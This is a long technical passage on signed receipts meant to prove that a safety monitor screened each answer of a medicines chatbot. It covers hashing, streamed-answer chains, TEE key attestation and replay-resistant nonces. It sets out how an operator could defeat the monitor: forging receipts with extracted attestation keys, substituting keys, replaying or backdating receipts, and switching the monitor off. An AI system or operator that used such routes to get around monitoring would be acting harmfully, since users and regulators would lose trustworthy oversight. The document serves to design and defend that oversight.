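Missing values also need a rule. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another draft format for signed decisions, requires the first receipt in a chain to omit the field that links to its predecessor. Leaving the field empty would mean the same to a human reader but would produce different bytes, and so a different signature.

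Chueayen's draft uses its own rules, which resemble JCS except in how they treat numbers. An issuer must round any value whose shortest form needs an exponent, such as 0.00001, because common programs write such values differently. The draft also prohibits data with duplicate names, since one program might read the first value and another the last. A checker needs to know which rules a receipt follows, and the `version` field can identify them.

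To avoid all these rules, the user's software could save the exact bytes it sent and received, and the monitor could hash the same bytes. This is simpler, but it fails if a server on the way rewrites the JSON or the user exports her conversation to another program. Canonical JSON tolerates both, but every program must apply the rules identically. Rundgren and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier scheme for XML, an older data format, had problems because programs interpreted its rules differently.

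### Deciding what to hash

The designer also has to choose which data the hashes cover. By default, AEX covers the whole response object, including details such as the count of words processed, so a user who has copied only the visible answer from her chat window could not recompute the hash. The example receipt covers just the question and the answer, both of which she can copy from the screen. If she follows up with "And for a child?", the request hash must also cover the earlier messages, because the question can't be understood without them.

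*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) considers how much to sign when an AI agent's traffic passes through an untrusted relay. A gateway signs a canonical form of the model's commands to the agent. Signing more than the commands would cause false alarms when a relay makes harmless changes, while signing less would let the relay alter a command unnoticed. The paper reports no false alarms on the harmless rewrites it tested. For a medicines chatbot, every word of the answer can affect safety, so the hash has to cover all of the text but can leave out billing data.

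The monitor must also hash the text that its classifier reads, which AIR does not guarantee. Tsyrulnikov notes that the hashed data may differ from what the model consumed after preparation, such as splitting the text into tokens. Truncation would be more serious. If a classifier can read only 4,000 words and the wrapper cuts off the rest, a hash of the complete answer would suggest that the monitor had examined advice that its classifier never received. A user cannot detect this from the receipt, so the regulator has to check the wrapper's code for it before approving the wrapper.

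### Answers that arrive in pieces

A chatbot that displays its answer as it writes sends the answer in small pieces, or chunks. AEX links these chunks in a hash chain, in which each new value depends on everything before it. Signing each chunk separately would be wasteful and would not reveal a missing one.

Let r be the hash of the request. Let e be the hash of the request after any permitted changes, or r again if there were none. Cᵢ is the chunk in position i, JCS(Cᵢ) is its canonical form, and a comma joins two values end to end. Leaving out some fixed labels that keep the different kinds of hash apart, the chain is

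```
chain_0 = SHA-256(r, e)
H_i     = SHA-256(i, JCS(C_i))
chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i-1), H_i)
```

The last value of the chain serves as the response hash, and the issuer signs it. Suppose the painkiller answer arrives as three chunks:

```
C_1 = "You can take up to"       chain_1 = SHA-256(chain_0, H_1)
C_2 = " eight tablets"           chain_2 = SHA-256(chain_1, H_2)
C_3 = " in 24 hours."            chain_3 = SHA-256(chain_2, H_3)
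```

The user's software computes the same values as the chunks come in and compares its final result with the signed chain_3. If somebody changes the second chunk to " eighty tablets", H_2 changes, and so do chain_2 and chain_3. Swapping two chunks changes their hashes because each hash includes the position. If the last chunk goes missing, the software has only chain_2, which doesn't match chain_3. This matters because without the last chunk the answer reads "You can take up to eight tablets", with no time period.

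The chain also starts from the request. If the same three chunks answered a question about children's tablets, chain_3 would be different, so an operator could not reuse the answer's hash for another question.

The chain depends on the chunk boundaries as well as the words. If a server merges the last two chunks into " eight tablets in 24 hours.", the user reads the same sentence but her software computes a different result. Someone who saved only the finished text cannot recompute the chain. An ordinary hash of the complete text is therefore better for a wrapper that holds back the answer until the monitor has finished, and the example receipt uses one. A chain is useful when the wrapper releases text during screening, but the user's software then has to store the chunk boundaries.

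AEX also allows signed checkpoints partway through a stream. If the connection drops after a checkpoint at the second chunk, the user's software can confirm that the first two chunks are genuine and report that the rest is missing. In Guan's prototype, checking took a median of 0.5 milliseconds for a complete answer and 0.8 milliseconds for a stream with a checkpoint.

A checkpoint could carry a provisional verdict, but "allowed" after two chunks would not cover the third, which could change the answer's meaning with words like " every hour." A receipt for a streamed answer still needs a final verdict on the complete text, signed after the last chunk.

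### Changes that the gateway is allowed to make

Operators often add their own instructions to a user's question before the model sees it. The medicines chatbot might receive "Answer in plain language and recommend a pharmacist", followed by the question. If the receipt contained the hash of this longer text, the user could not recompute that hash, because she has only her own question.

AEX lets the user's software choose whether the request hash covers the whole request, the whole request except for named fields, or only named fields. Excluding a field is useful when a gateway adds something harmless, such as a tracking number. When the software names the fields to cover, the hash also records which of them were absent. For example, the software could name `question` and `system_text` but send only the question. If a server on the way inserted a `system_text`, the altered request would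 no longer match the hash.

A gateway may have good reasons to add text to a request. When it does so, it signs a statement, which Guan calls a request-transform receipt, giving the request's hash before and after the change and a label for the policy it followed. Several gateways can each add a statement, and each statement must start from the hash at which the previous one ended. All the statements must use the same choice of fields and the same nonce, so no gateway can quietly switch to a looser rule. The user can then check who changed her request and in what order. She cannot read the added text, and Guan states explicitly that AEX does not prove the absence of hidden instructions.

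A screening receipt usually doesn't need this machinery, because the wrapper receives the user's question before the operator adds anything and can hash it as it arrived. Chueayen's draft likewise hashes the request before redacting sensitive details, so that anyone with the original can reproduce the hash. If the regulator wants a record of the operator's instructions, the wrapper could add a second hash of the expanded request, which an auditor with access to those instructions could check.

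Changes to the answer are more dangerous. If a gateway removes personal details from an answer after the monitor has allowed it, the user's copy no longer matches the response hash. AEX handles this with one signed statement about the original answer and another for each later change, ending with the hash of the version the user received. The user can recompute only that last hash and must rely on signatures for the earlier ones. AEX forbids checkpoints when a streamed answer is edited this way, because a verified opening of the original answer may not be the opening of the edited one.

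These signatures identify who edited the answer, but they do not show that the edit was harmless, as Guan also points out. If a faulty filter mistook "in 24 hours" for personal information and deleted it, the user would receive "You can take up to eight tablets", and every signature would still be valid. The monitor would have approved the sentence with the time limit still in it. The operator should therefore screen the answer after all edits are made.

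This order is not always possible. A hospital that offers the chatbot to its staff might run its own gateway, which removes patients' names from the answer after it leaves the operator's wrapper. The hospital can sign a statement linking the edited answer to the original. An auditor who has only the edited version would then have to trust the hospital's gateway as well as the monitor.

### Which fields somebody can confirm

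A valid signature shows that the monitor's key signed every field, but the fields may still be false. Tsyrulnikov sorts the 18 fields of AIR by whether anyone can check them against other evidence. For 12 of them, a reader has to trust the signing program. Anyone with the right material can check another four, and the remaining two become reliable only after a comparison with the attestation. His scheme gives the following result for the example receipt.

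| Basis for believing the field | Fields in the example receipt |
|---|---|
| The signing program's word | `version`, `receipt_id`, `issued_at`, `verdict`, `monitor`, `policy` |
| Comparison with material that the checker holds | `request_hash` and `response_hash` (the texts), `nonce` (the value the user's software chose), `monitor_hash` and `policy_hash` (the hashes the regulator published) |
| Comparison with the attestation | `measurement`, `attestation_hash` |

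The signing program, not the hardware, puts the measurement in the receipt, so a dishonest program could copy in the measurement of an approved one. The measurement counts as evidence only after the checker has obtained and verified the attestation and found in it the same measurement and the monitor's public key.

Names such as "dose-monitor 2.3" are labels that the operator assigns, so the example pairs each one with a hash. AIR includes a hash for the model but only a text label for the policy. A matching `monitor_hash` shows which weights the program reported but doesn't prove that it loaded them. To verify that it did, the regulator has to confirm that the approved program computes the hash from the weights it is about to use.

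The time on a receipt can be wrong even if the monitor is honest. Tsyrulnikov points out that a program in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves takes the time from the host machine, which the operator may control. An operator who set the clock back could screen an answer in March and get a receipt dated January. Proving that a receipt existed by a certain date requires a record kept by someone else.

AIR also has a field in which the program states whether it is running in "production" or "evaluation" mode. Checkers may use this field only to reject receipts from test systems, never as a reason to trust a receipt. Tsyrulnikov explains that the IETF group working on attestation removed a similar field from an earlier format because a device's statement about its own security proves nothing.

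The user also has to trust the program for the verdict, the reason for having a receipt, because the two texts don't show what the monitor decided about them. That trust rests indirectly on the attestation and the regulator's review of the code that produces the verdict. An auditor with the texts, the weights and the policy file could run the classifier again. A matching verdict would be good evidence, but a mismatch would not prove cheating, because the same model can give slightly different results from one run to the next on a GPU. An answer that scored 0.49 against a threshold of 0.5 might score 0.51 the second time. If the receipt included the score as well as the verdict, the auditor could tell such a borderline case from an answer that the classifier should clearly have blocked.

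## Protecting the signing key and tying it to the monitor

In the medicines case, the approved wrapper would generate a new signing key each time it starts and keep it only in the TEE's protected memory. The key needs no backup, because after a restart users can still check old receipts with the old public key and its attestation. Somebody has to archive that attestation, because the receipt contains only its hash.

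The regulator has to check that the wrapper's code has no function that exports the key or signs arbitrary text from the operator. With either function, the operator could produce false receipts, and the measurement would still match because the regulator had approved that code.

### Attesting every request or attesting a key

A wrapper could do without a signing key by requesting a new hardware attestation for every exchange and including a hash of the question, the answer and the verdict, much as Jin and colleagues' guardrail system does. The hardware would then sign the evidence directly, leaving no receipt key to steal or replace. The other option is to attest a key once and sign many receipts with it, as KNOX does.

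| | New attestation for every request | One attested key |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the evidence | 4 to 98 milliseconds | 0.1 to 0.45 milliseconds |
| Time to check it | 5 to 14 milliseconds | About 0.3 milliseconds, plus one attestation per key |
| Time to check 100,000 exchanges | 8 to 23 minutes | About half a minute |
| What the hardware signs | A hash of the exchange | The public key |

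These figures come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide. Attestation was slowest in Jin and colleagues' system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and fastest in KNOX on an Intel TEE, so its speed depends heavily on the platform. The 14-millisecond figure is calculated from percentages that Sakurai (2026) reports in *TEE Anchor* for checking an attestation from Intel's TDX, a type of TEE that protects a whole virtual machine. *Notarized Agents* measured 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt on a laptop and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, including encryption and a simulated public log.

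An enclave that made attestations one at a time, at 98 milliseconds each, could serve only about ten requests a second, but it could sign more than 2,000 receipts a second at 0.45 milliseconds each.

A long-lived key provides weaker evidence about the moment of screening than a new attestation for each receipt. If the attestation dates from the program's start, as Tsyrulnikov expects, a valid receipt shows that an attested program's key signed it, but not that the program was still in the attested state when it handled the request. A thief who copied the key could also use it on any computer, whereas without a receipt key an attacker would have to keep control of the TEE and request an attestation for each false receipt. A new attestation also includes the platform's current security version, so a checker can see immediately whether the operator has fallen behind on updates.

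The advantage of attesting every request is smaller than it looks, because the hardware measures the wrapper only when it loads. An attacker who later took over the wrapper through a bug could request genuine attestations for any hashes.

A reasonable compromise is for the wrapper to generate and attest a new key every hour and delete the old one. Even on the slower platform, attestation would take less than three seconds a day. The user's software would check each key's attestation once, then check only signatures.

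### Putting the key into the attestation

An attestation covers a key only if the hardware signs the two together. Tsyrulnikov's draft standard describes how to do this on two platforms. The procedure on AWS Nitro Enclaves is as follows.

1. The wrapper generates a key pair for Ed25519, a common signature scheme with 32-byte public keys.
2. It places the public key in a field called `user_data` and requests an attestation document from the Nitro Security Module, the component that issues them.
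3. The module adds the wrapper's measurements and signs the whole document, including `user_data`. Its certificates lead back to Amazon's root certificate.
4. The wrapper hashes the document exactly as the module returned it and includes this hash in every receipt.
5. The user's software verifies the document, compares the measurements with those the regulator published, and confirms that the key in `user_data` is the one that verifies the receipt.

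Intel's attestation, called a quote, has a 64-byte field named REPORTDATA for the program's own data. A public key would fit, but Tsyrulnikov's method also covers the key for the encrypted connection and a nonce, and together these take up 96 bytes. The wrapper therefore fills the field with a hash:

```
REPORTDATA = SHA-512(label, platform, version,
                     connection_key, signing_key, nonce, evidence)
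```

SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes. The label distinguishes this hash from hashes made for other purposes. `evidence` is an optional hash of further documents about the platform. The wrapper also prefixes most fields with their length. Without the lengths, the fields "ab" and "c" would produce the same bytes as "a" and "bc", so two different sets of inputs could share a hash.

Nobody can recover the signing key from this hash, so the wrapper has to send the hash's inputs along with the quote. The user's software then recomputes the hash and rejects the quote if the result differs from REPORTDATA.

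It is also easier to compare the wrong measurements with TDX, because it reports separate values for the virtual machine's firmware, the firmware's settings, the operating system and the applications. Tsyrulnikov's format requires the first three but makes the registers that usually cover applications optional. If a receipt omits those registers, the user can confirm that the key belongs to a machine with the expected operating system, but not that it belongs to the monitor. Under the draft, checkers must therefore require whichever register identifies the program. They must also reject a TEE that reports debug mode, because the machine's owner may be able to read the TEE's memory in that mode.

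Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has so far enforced the complete binding only on Nitro. On TDX, its software puts the hash of a start-up quote in the receipt and binds the key through a separate attestation. Under the draft, this combination does not count as proof that a receipt came from a TEE.

### Key substitution

A checker could easily leave out the comparison of keys, since every other check would still pass. Suppose the medicines company runs the genuine monitor on one machine and so has a genuine attestation. It then generates another key pair on an ordinary computer and uses it to sign an "allowed" receipt for an answer that no monitor has examined. The receipt includes the approved measurement and the hash of the genuine attestation. If the user's software takes the public key from the company's website, it finds a valid signature, a valid attestation and the right measurement.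 Only the key in the attestation doesn't match.

Tsyrulnikov describes a version of this attack in which an attacker who can run code inside the TEE steals the signing key and pairs it with a new attestation, possibly of a different program. Comparing the keys exposes this too. His receipts contain no public key, so the checker must get it from somewhere else, and the safest source is the attestation, once verified.

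A correctly bound key is still unsafe if the wrapper uses it for anything besides signing receipts. Many protocols require a server to prove its identity by signing a challenge, a piece of data that the other side chooses. If the wrapper used its receipt key for this, the operator could send it an unsigned receipt as the challenge, containing the hashes of an unscreened answer and the verdict "allowed". The wrapper would sign it as a routine identity check, and the operator would have a valid receipt.

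Tsyrulnikov's draft therefore allows the key to sign only receipts. A program that also needs to secure connections, issue access tokens or sign logs must generate and attest a separate key for each job. This is why the TDX formula has separate places for the connection key and the signing key.

### Replacing and revoking keys

*Notarized Agents* proposes a simple scheme for routine key replacement. Every new key gets a new identifier, and the old keys stay on a signed public list so that people can still check earlier receipts. Users' software may rely on its copy of the list for up to 24 hours, so users can go a day without learning that a key has been withdrawn.

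Theft is harder to deal with. Suppose an attacker copies the monitor's key on 1 March and the regulator finds out on 20 April. If users rejected every receipt signed with that key, they would lose good evidence from February. They can't rely on the date inside a receipt to tell whether it was signed before the theft, because the thief can write any date.

*Notarized Agents* instead uses the clock of a transparency log, a public, append-only record that can prove it contains a given entry. Each receipt goes into the log soon after the signer creates it, and the log adds its own timestamp. Independent witnesses countersign the state of the log, so its operator cannot rewrite it undetected. A checker rejects any receipt logged at or after the key's revocation. Backdating a receipt does not help the thief, who cannot insert it into an earlier part of the log.

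The result depends on which date the regulator chooses for the revocation:

| Receipt | Date inside | Time in the log | Revoked from 20 April | Revoked from 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 10 February | 10 February | Accepted | Accepted |
| Genuine | 15 March | 15 March | Accepted | Rejected |
| Forged in March | 15 March | 15 March | Accepted | Rejected |
| Forged in May | 10 February | 2 May | Rejected | Rejected |

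*Notarized Agents* acknowledges that receipts forged in the weeks between the theft and the revocation still pass verification. If the regulator knew the day of the theft, it could backdate the revocation to that day, but genuine receipts from those weeks would fail too. Hourly keys would reduce this loss, since a thief who got in once would have only one hour's key. Even with hourly keys, the log matters, because without it the thief could keep signing receipts dated to that hour.

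This method works only for receipts that reached the log before the revocation, and only if someone other than the operator runs the log. Tsyrulnikov adds that an entry shows when the log received a receipt, not when the screening happened.

The regulator may also need to withdraw approval from a monitor if it finds a bug in it, or from a machine whose hardware is no longer secure. Tsyrulnikov's format has no mechanism for either and relies on the checker's own lists and the hardware vendor. Intel runs a service that supplies revocation lists and current security information for its platforms. Sakurai points out that somebody must first report a compromised machine to the vendor, and the vendor may take time to act.

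### TEE.fail

This arrangement depends on the hardware being able to keep a secret from the machine's owner. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that current server hardware often cannot. *TEE.fail*, a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reports that someone with physical access to a server can break its protection using equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier estimates for comparable equipment were around $170,000.

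Researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with Intel's highest trust status. With these keys they could sign attestations for programs that were not running in a TEE, and the standard checks accepted them. They also passed off a GPU attestation from another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads without protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted the signing keys of a program inside a protected virtual machine, the same kind of key that signs receipts.

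The same researchers also broke into the TEE of one machine in Secret Network, a blockchain project whose machines all shared one master key. They obtained that key and could then read the whole network's confidential data. An operator with fifty monitors should therefore let each generate its own key, even though users' software must then check fifty attestations.

The vendors do not consider these attacks failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no mitigations. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that Intel took the same position. In a statement on two similar attacks from the previous month, Intel declined to register them as vulnerabilities and advised people who rely on a platform to understand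 how well its owner protects it physically. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update.

AMD has sometimes done more than its stated scope requires. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD describes another attack that needs physical access and calls it out of scope, but lists updates from December 2025 that reduce the risk.

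Attackers do not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Milan, an older generation of AMD's server processors. The attack extracted the secret from which the processor derives its attestation signing key. Guards around a data centre would not stop such an attack.

### When the operator owns the machines

Companies often use TEEs to protect their own data on rented machines, where the likely attacker is an outsider or a rogue employee of the data centre. A screening receipt, however, has to withstand attacks by the medicines company it is meant to check. That company may own the server that runs the monitor, in which case it can open the server whenever it likes, and $1,000 is very little for a company that runs an AI service.

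If the company had an extracted attestation key, it could generate its own receipt key, forge an attestation that the approved monitor holds that key, and sign "allowed" on every answer. The attestation would look genuine to the user's software and contain the right measurement and key. Requiring a new attestation for every request would not help, because the company could forge those too.

The security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the vendors' position. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he acknowledges that the attacks require physical access, "but that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to ..." His point applies fully to receipts. The vendors can fairly answer that they had already published their products' limits. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had also pointed out, months before TEE.fail, that users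 have to trust the place where the machine is kept.

A receipt from the operator's own server is still better evidence than an entry in the operator's log. Anyone with access to the log can add a false line, while forging attestations takes a deliberate fraud that several employees would probably know about. Receipts can also expose honest mistakes. The software flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers for its contractors would not have produced false attestations, so a missing receipt could have revealed the gap. But a user who suspects the operator of deliberate deception needs some assurance that the operator can't get at the hardware.

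### Moving the monitor to somebody else's data centre

The obvious remedy is for the operator to rent the monitor's machine from a cloud provider. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) treat the data centre as a disinterested third party that both sides can trust. They argue that a provider caught tampering with its customers' machines would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

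This argument is sensible for a small medicines company that rents from a large provider, but much weaker when the provider has an interest in the result. Google, for example, runs both AI services and the data centres that serve them, so a monitor of Google's chatbot in a Google data centre would have no independent host.

Insiders are another concern. In an announcement by KU Leuven (2025), the team behind one of the earlier physical attacks warned that data-centre maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could have the necessary access and leave no trace. Surveillance mainly threatens the privacy of users' questions, since a government that wants to read them gains nothing by forging "allowed" receipts. An operator could bribe a technician, but would have to find one with access to the right machine and keep the arrangement secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and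 the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, points to the armed guards and biometric checks at large data centres. It argues that a hardware attack there would involve enough people to leave evidence or produce a whistleblower.

With this remedy, the user trusts the cloud provider, its staff and its physical security instead of the operator. She also needs proof that the monitor runs there.

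### Proving where the machine is

An ordinary attestation identifies the program and the type of hardware, but not where the hardware is located. So an operator could rent a cloud machine for show while running the monitor on a compromised server in its own office.

Rezabek and colleagues propose a second piece of evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records what software a machine has started. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own machines. The method links the TEE's measurements to the TPM's, so an operator can't combine an attestation from one machine with the TPM of another. The team built it on Intel machines in Google's cloud. It doesn't work with AMD's TEE, which does not yet record enough about a running system.

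Producing the TPM's evidence takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to the team's own measurements, which Sakurai cites. That would be a long delay on every request, but it hardly matters once per key. Sakurai's more serious objection is that a TPM adds its own weaknesses, and researchers have attacked some TPMs without physical access. Rezabek and colleagues reply that if the link to the TPM fails, the user still has the ordinary guarantees of a TEE. But TEE.fail removed those guarantees for users who distrust the operator.

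Some cloud providers already sign a statement that a machine is theirs. The Ritual employee's essay describes Nitro as the simplest case, because Amazon's signature covers both the program's measurement and the fact that it runs at Amazon. The essay also argues that Nitro is not a TEE in the usual sense, because it doesn't encrypt memory and the user has to trust Amazon. Microsoft's Azure also certifies that a machine is its own, but the Intel or AMD hardware there attests a layer of Microsoft's software and not the customer's program directly. Google had no such statement for its Intel and AMD machines when the essay appeared, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own hardware and get an attestation that looked as if it came from Google.

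### Lists of approved processors

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users could accept only processors known to be in secure places. Every server processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation or in the vendor's certificates. An organisation can sign a list of the identifiers it vouches for, and the user's software checks that the monitor's processor is on the list. An attacker who steals an attestation key from an unlisted machine can't use it to pass this check, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier.

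Sakurai's tool does this with ordinary digital certificates. It added about 5 milliseconds to checking an attestation, and looking up whether the organisation had revoked a machine took at most one more millisecond. The organisation can remove a machine from its list without waiting for the vendor. Several other schemes exist, and they differ mainly in who signs.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware |
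|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for machines of registered cloud providers | AMD |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner, or somebody acting for the owner | Intel |
| Sakurai's TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Mainly Intel so far |

The alliance is separate from Rezabek and colleagues' paper of the same name, although it plans to use their method. Its members currently send people to confirm which machines are in which buildings. Users therefore trust a group instead of one company, but the process is slow, and the Ritual employee doubts in their essay that it can be done for large numbers of processors.

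Intel's scheme is the most developed. Benny_Intel announced a tool that extracts the identifiers it needs in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum. But Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) acknowledge in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. If the medicines company signs an endorsement for its own server, the user learns that the server belongs to the company, which is what she was worried about. The signature has to come from the cloud provider, or from the regulator after an inspection.

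An endorsement can also remain valid after it stops being true. The format has no way to revoke an individual endorsement, and Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default. If a cloud provider sold an endorsed machine after two years, the buyer could use its endorsement for three more. A factory reset prevents this, because it gives the machine a new identifier that no old endorsement matches.

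An operator could also extract a server's attestation key before moving the server into a guarded data centre. The processor would get onto the list legitimately, but the operator would already have the key. Sakurai says the tool does not protect against tampering during supply, but suggests that organisations reset machines when they install them. A regulator that approves processors should require this reset and prefer machines that the operator has never owned.

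### Requiring more than one signer

The operator could instead send each exchange to two monitors hosted by different organisations, and the user's software could require a receipt from both. To fake a screened answer, the medicines company would have to compromise both hosts or persuade both to cheat, so the user only has to trust that at least one of them is honest. *Notarized Agents* relies on a similar idea for AI agents, where a genuine action involving several services should leave a receipt from each.

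The hosts must be independent for this to work. Two monitors in the medicines company's server room add almost no protection, because the company can open both machines. Two cloud providers that use the same Intel processors would still share any weakness in those processors that software can exploit. A monitor on Nitro and another on a regulator's servers would share fewer weaknesses.

The Ritual employee's essay points out that adding hosts makes records harder to falsify but secrets easier to steal. A second monitor gives another organisation's hardware access to the user's question about painkillers, and a break-in at either host could expose it. Both hosts also need hardware that can run a classifier. Since the same classifier can give slightly different scores on different GPUs, the two hosts will occasionally disagree about a borderline answer. The wrapper should then withhold the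 answer, because releasing it would leave the user with one "allowed" receipt and one "blocked" receipt, which is also what she would see if one host had been compromised.

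## Stopping old or borrowed receipts from passing as new

Security engineers call it a *replay* when somebody presents old evidence as if it were new. Suppose a woman asks the medicines chatbot how many painkiller tablets she can take in a day, and the monitor screens the answer and signs a receipt. Half a minute later, a man asks the same question in the same words, and the operator sends him her saved answer and receipt. His software accepts the receipt because the signature is valid and the hashes match his question and answer, even though the monitor never ran for him.

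### When reuse does harm

The man has lost very little, because the monitor examined the exact words on his screen half a minute earlier and a second run would almost certainly have given the same verdict. An honest operator might well save popular answers to reduce its computing costs and see no point in screening each one again.

Reusing a receipt does more harm when something has changed that the two hashes don't cover. Suppose the regulator learns on Tuesday that a painkiller is more dangerous than it thought, and approves stricter rules. The operator could replay Monday's receipts to keep presenting the old advice as screened. A careful checker would notice the old `policy_hash`, but only after fetching the regulator's new list. If the monitor takes the user's age from her account, the operator could also reuse an adult's receipt when giving the same answer to a child.

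Replay can also hide the fact that a monitor has stopped running. An operator could screen ten thousand common questions in January, switch the monitor off, and hand out valid receipts for those questions all year. Only people with unusual questions would get no receipt. An inspector who tested the chatbot with common questions about painkillers would find nothing wrong.

### A nonce from the user

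The user's software prevents all of this with a nonce, a new random value that it sends with each question. It accepts only a receipt that contains that value. In the example receipt, the woman's nonce is `e3b7…50d2`. The man's software sends a different one, say `18c6…f2a9`, so it rejects her receipt. The operator can't change the nonce in her receipt without invalidating the signature, and it can't prepare a receipt for him in advance because it doesn't know what his nonce will be. It has to pass his nonce to the monitor and get a new signature.

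Tsyrulnikov requires the nonce to have at least 64 bits of randomness, so an operator has at most one chance in 18 quintillion of guessing it. Guan includes the nonce in the request hash, which also makes short questions harder to guess from the hash. An auditor then needs both the nonce and the question to recompute the hash. Guan's format also lets the user's software require a signed record, so a service that can't supply one must return an error. Otherwise, an operator could ignore the nonce and send an answer without a signed record.

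A new signature does not always mean a new screening, because a wrapper could store the verdict from 09:14 and sign it again with the man's nonce without running the classifier. The regulator has to decide whether the approved code may reuse verdicts this way, and for how long.

The checker also has to compare the nonce it issued with the one in the evidence, which is easy to forget. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that Veraison, widely available open-source software for checking attestations, skipped this comparison for evidence from a Trusted Platform Module. It issued a nonce and repeated a nonce in its result, but never compared its own with the one in the evidence, so old evidence passed. After Sokolov added one line of code and a rule comparing the two values, the same evidence passed in its own session and failed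 when he replayed it in a later one. He used a simulated module, but the mistake was in the checking software. Veraison's code for AMD's TEE did make the comparison.

### Identifiers, age limits and sequence numbers

Some users will have software that sends no nonce. Three other fields can help them, though none of the three is as strong.

Every receipt has a random *identifier*, and a checker can keep a list of the identifiers it has seen. At the 16 bytes that Tsyrulnikov specifies, a hundred million of them take up 1.6 gigabytes. If the woman asks her question again and gets the same receipt, her software finds the identifier on its list. The man's software has never seen it and accepts the receipt. A list shared by all users would catch the reuse, but somebody would have to run it. (A public transparency log could do the job.)

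*Notarized Agents* identifies duplicate receipts by their contents rather than by a random identifier. Receipts count as one event if they have the same key, owner's token, action type, hashes and time to the second. A random identifier suits a chatbot better, because two people can ask the same question in the same second and get separate screenings.

An *age limit* makes old receipts useless. Tsyrulnikov's rule is

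now − maximum age ≤ time on the receipt ≤ now + allowance for clock errors.

With a maximum age of 60 seconds and an allowance of 5 seconds, a checker accepts the woman's receipt, dated 09:14:07, from 09:14:02 until 09:15:07. The man's request falls within that period. If somebody asked the painkiller question every ten seconds, the operator could still screen about one request in six and reuse the receipt for the rest. An age limit does let checkers delete old identifiers from their lists, since an expired receipt would fail anyway.

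The limit also depends on the monitor's clock, which the operator may control. An operator who set the clock a week ahead could screen common questions today and save the receipts to use next week. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which describes running AI features on private messages inside TEEs, offers a partial remedy. AMD's hardware gives the protected machine a counter of elapsed time that the host can't influence, and the machine sets its clock from an authenticated time server at start-up. Even with an accurate clock, the receipt provides what Tsyrulnikov calls "recentness, not freshness", because it was not made in response to the user's challenge.

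A *sequence number*, which the example receipt leaves out, increases by one with each receipt. It does little against replay, because an old receipt keeps its old number and its signature stays valid. Gaps can indicate missing receipts to someone who sees the whole series, but a user who gets receipts 4,811 and 4,977 learns only that other people used the chatbot in between. The count also resets whenever the monitor restarts. Tsyrulnikov therefore forbids checkers from treating the number alone as a sign of freshness or replay.

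The table shows which reuses of the example receipt succeed. The results in the middle column are for a system with a 60-second age limit and a list of identifiers on each user's device.

| Attempted reuse | Hashes and signature only | Age limit and identifiers added | Nonce added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman asks again after 30 seconds and gets the same answer and receipt | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
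| The man gets her answer and receipt after 30 seconds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The man gets her answer and receipt the next day | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| The man gets her receipt with a different answer | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The man gets her answer with a receipt made last week, with the clock set ahead | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

### Why a nonce convinces only the person who chose it

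A nonce works because the user knows her software has just generated it. If the monitor chose the nonce, she couldn't tell a value generated today from one generated last month, since either would be a random value she had never seen before.

*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) describes signed reports in which an operator shows that its AI agent refused a set of attacks. For each report, the operator picks a random seed that determines the details of the test run, so a log recorded under one seed won't match another. But an operator can run the tests in January, keep the seed and the log together, and publish both as new in June. Sabey recommends deriving each seed from the previous report, which fixes the order of the reports but not their dates, since an operator could still produce the whole series in one afternoon. Sabey therefore also advises registering reports with an outside timestamping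 service.

An auditor of the medicines chatbot has the same difficulty even when users chose the nonces. Suppose the operator bypassed the monitor throughout March but saved every question, answer and nonce. In May, with an audit approaching, it sets the clock back to March and runs them all through the genuine monitor. The resulting receipts have the right hashes, the users' nonces and plausible dates. A user who expected a receipt in March would know that none came, but the auditor didn't issue the nonces and can't tell when the monitor received them.

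Tsyrulnikov also notes that a nonce shows freshness only to the party that issued it. Later auditors need an outside source of time, such as log timestamps. These expose receipts forged with a stolen key, because a receipt made in May cannot get a timestamp from March.

The stamp only shows the latest time the receipt could have been signed. To show the earliest, the monitor could include in the receipt an unpredictable value that a trusted party publishes at regular intervals. A receipt containing the value published at 09:00 can't have been signed before 09:00. Tsyrulnikov mentions a related mechanism, called epoch markers, for cases where the checker doesn't trust the monitor's clock, but his format has no field for one yet.

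### Old and borrowed attestations

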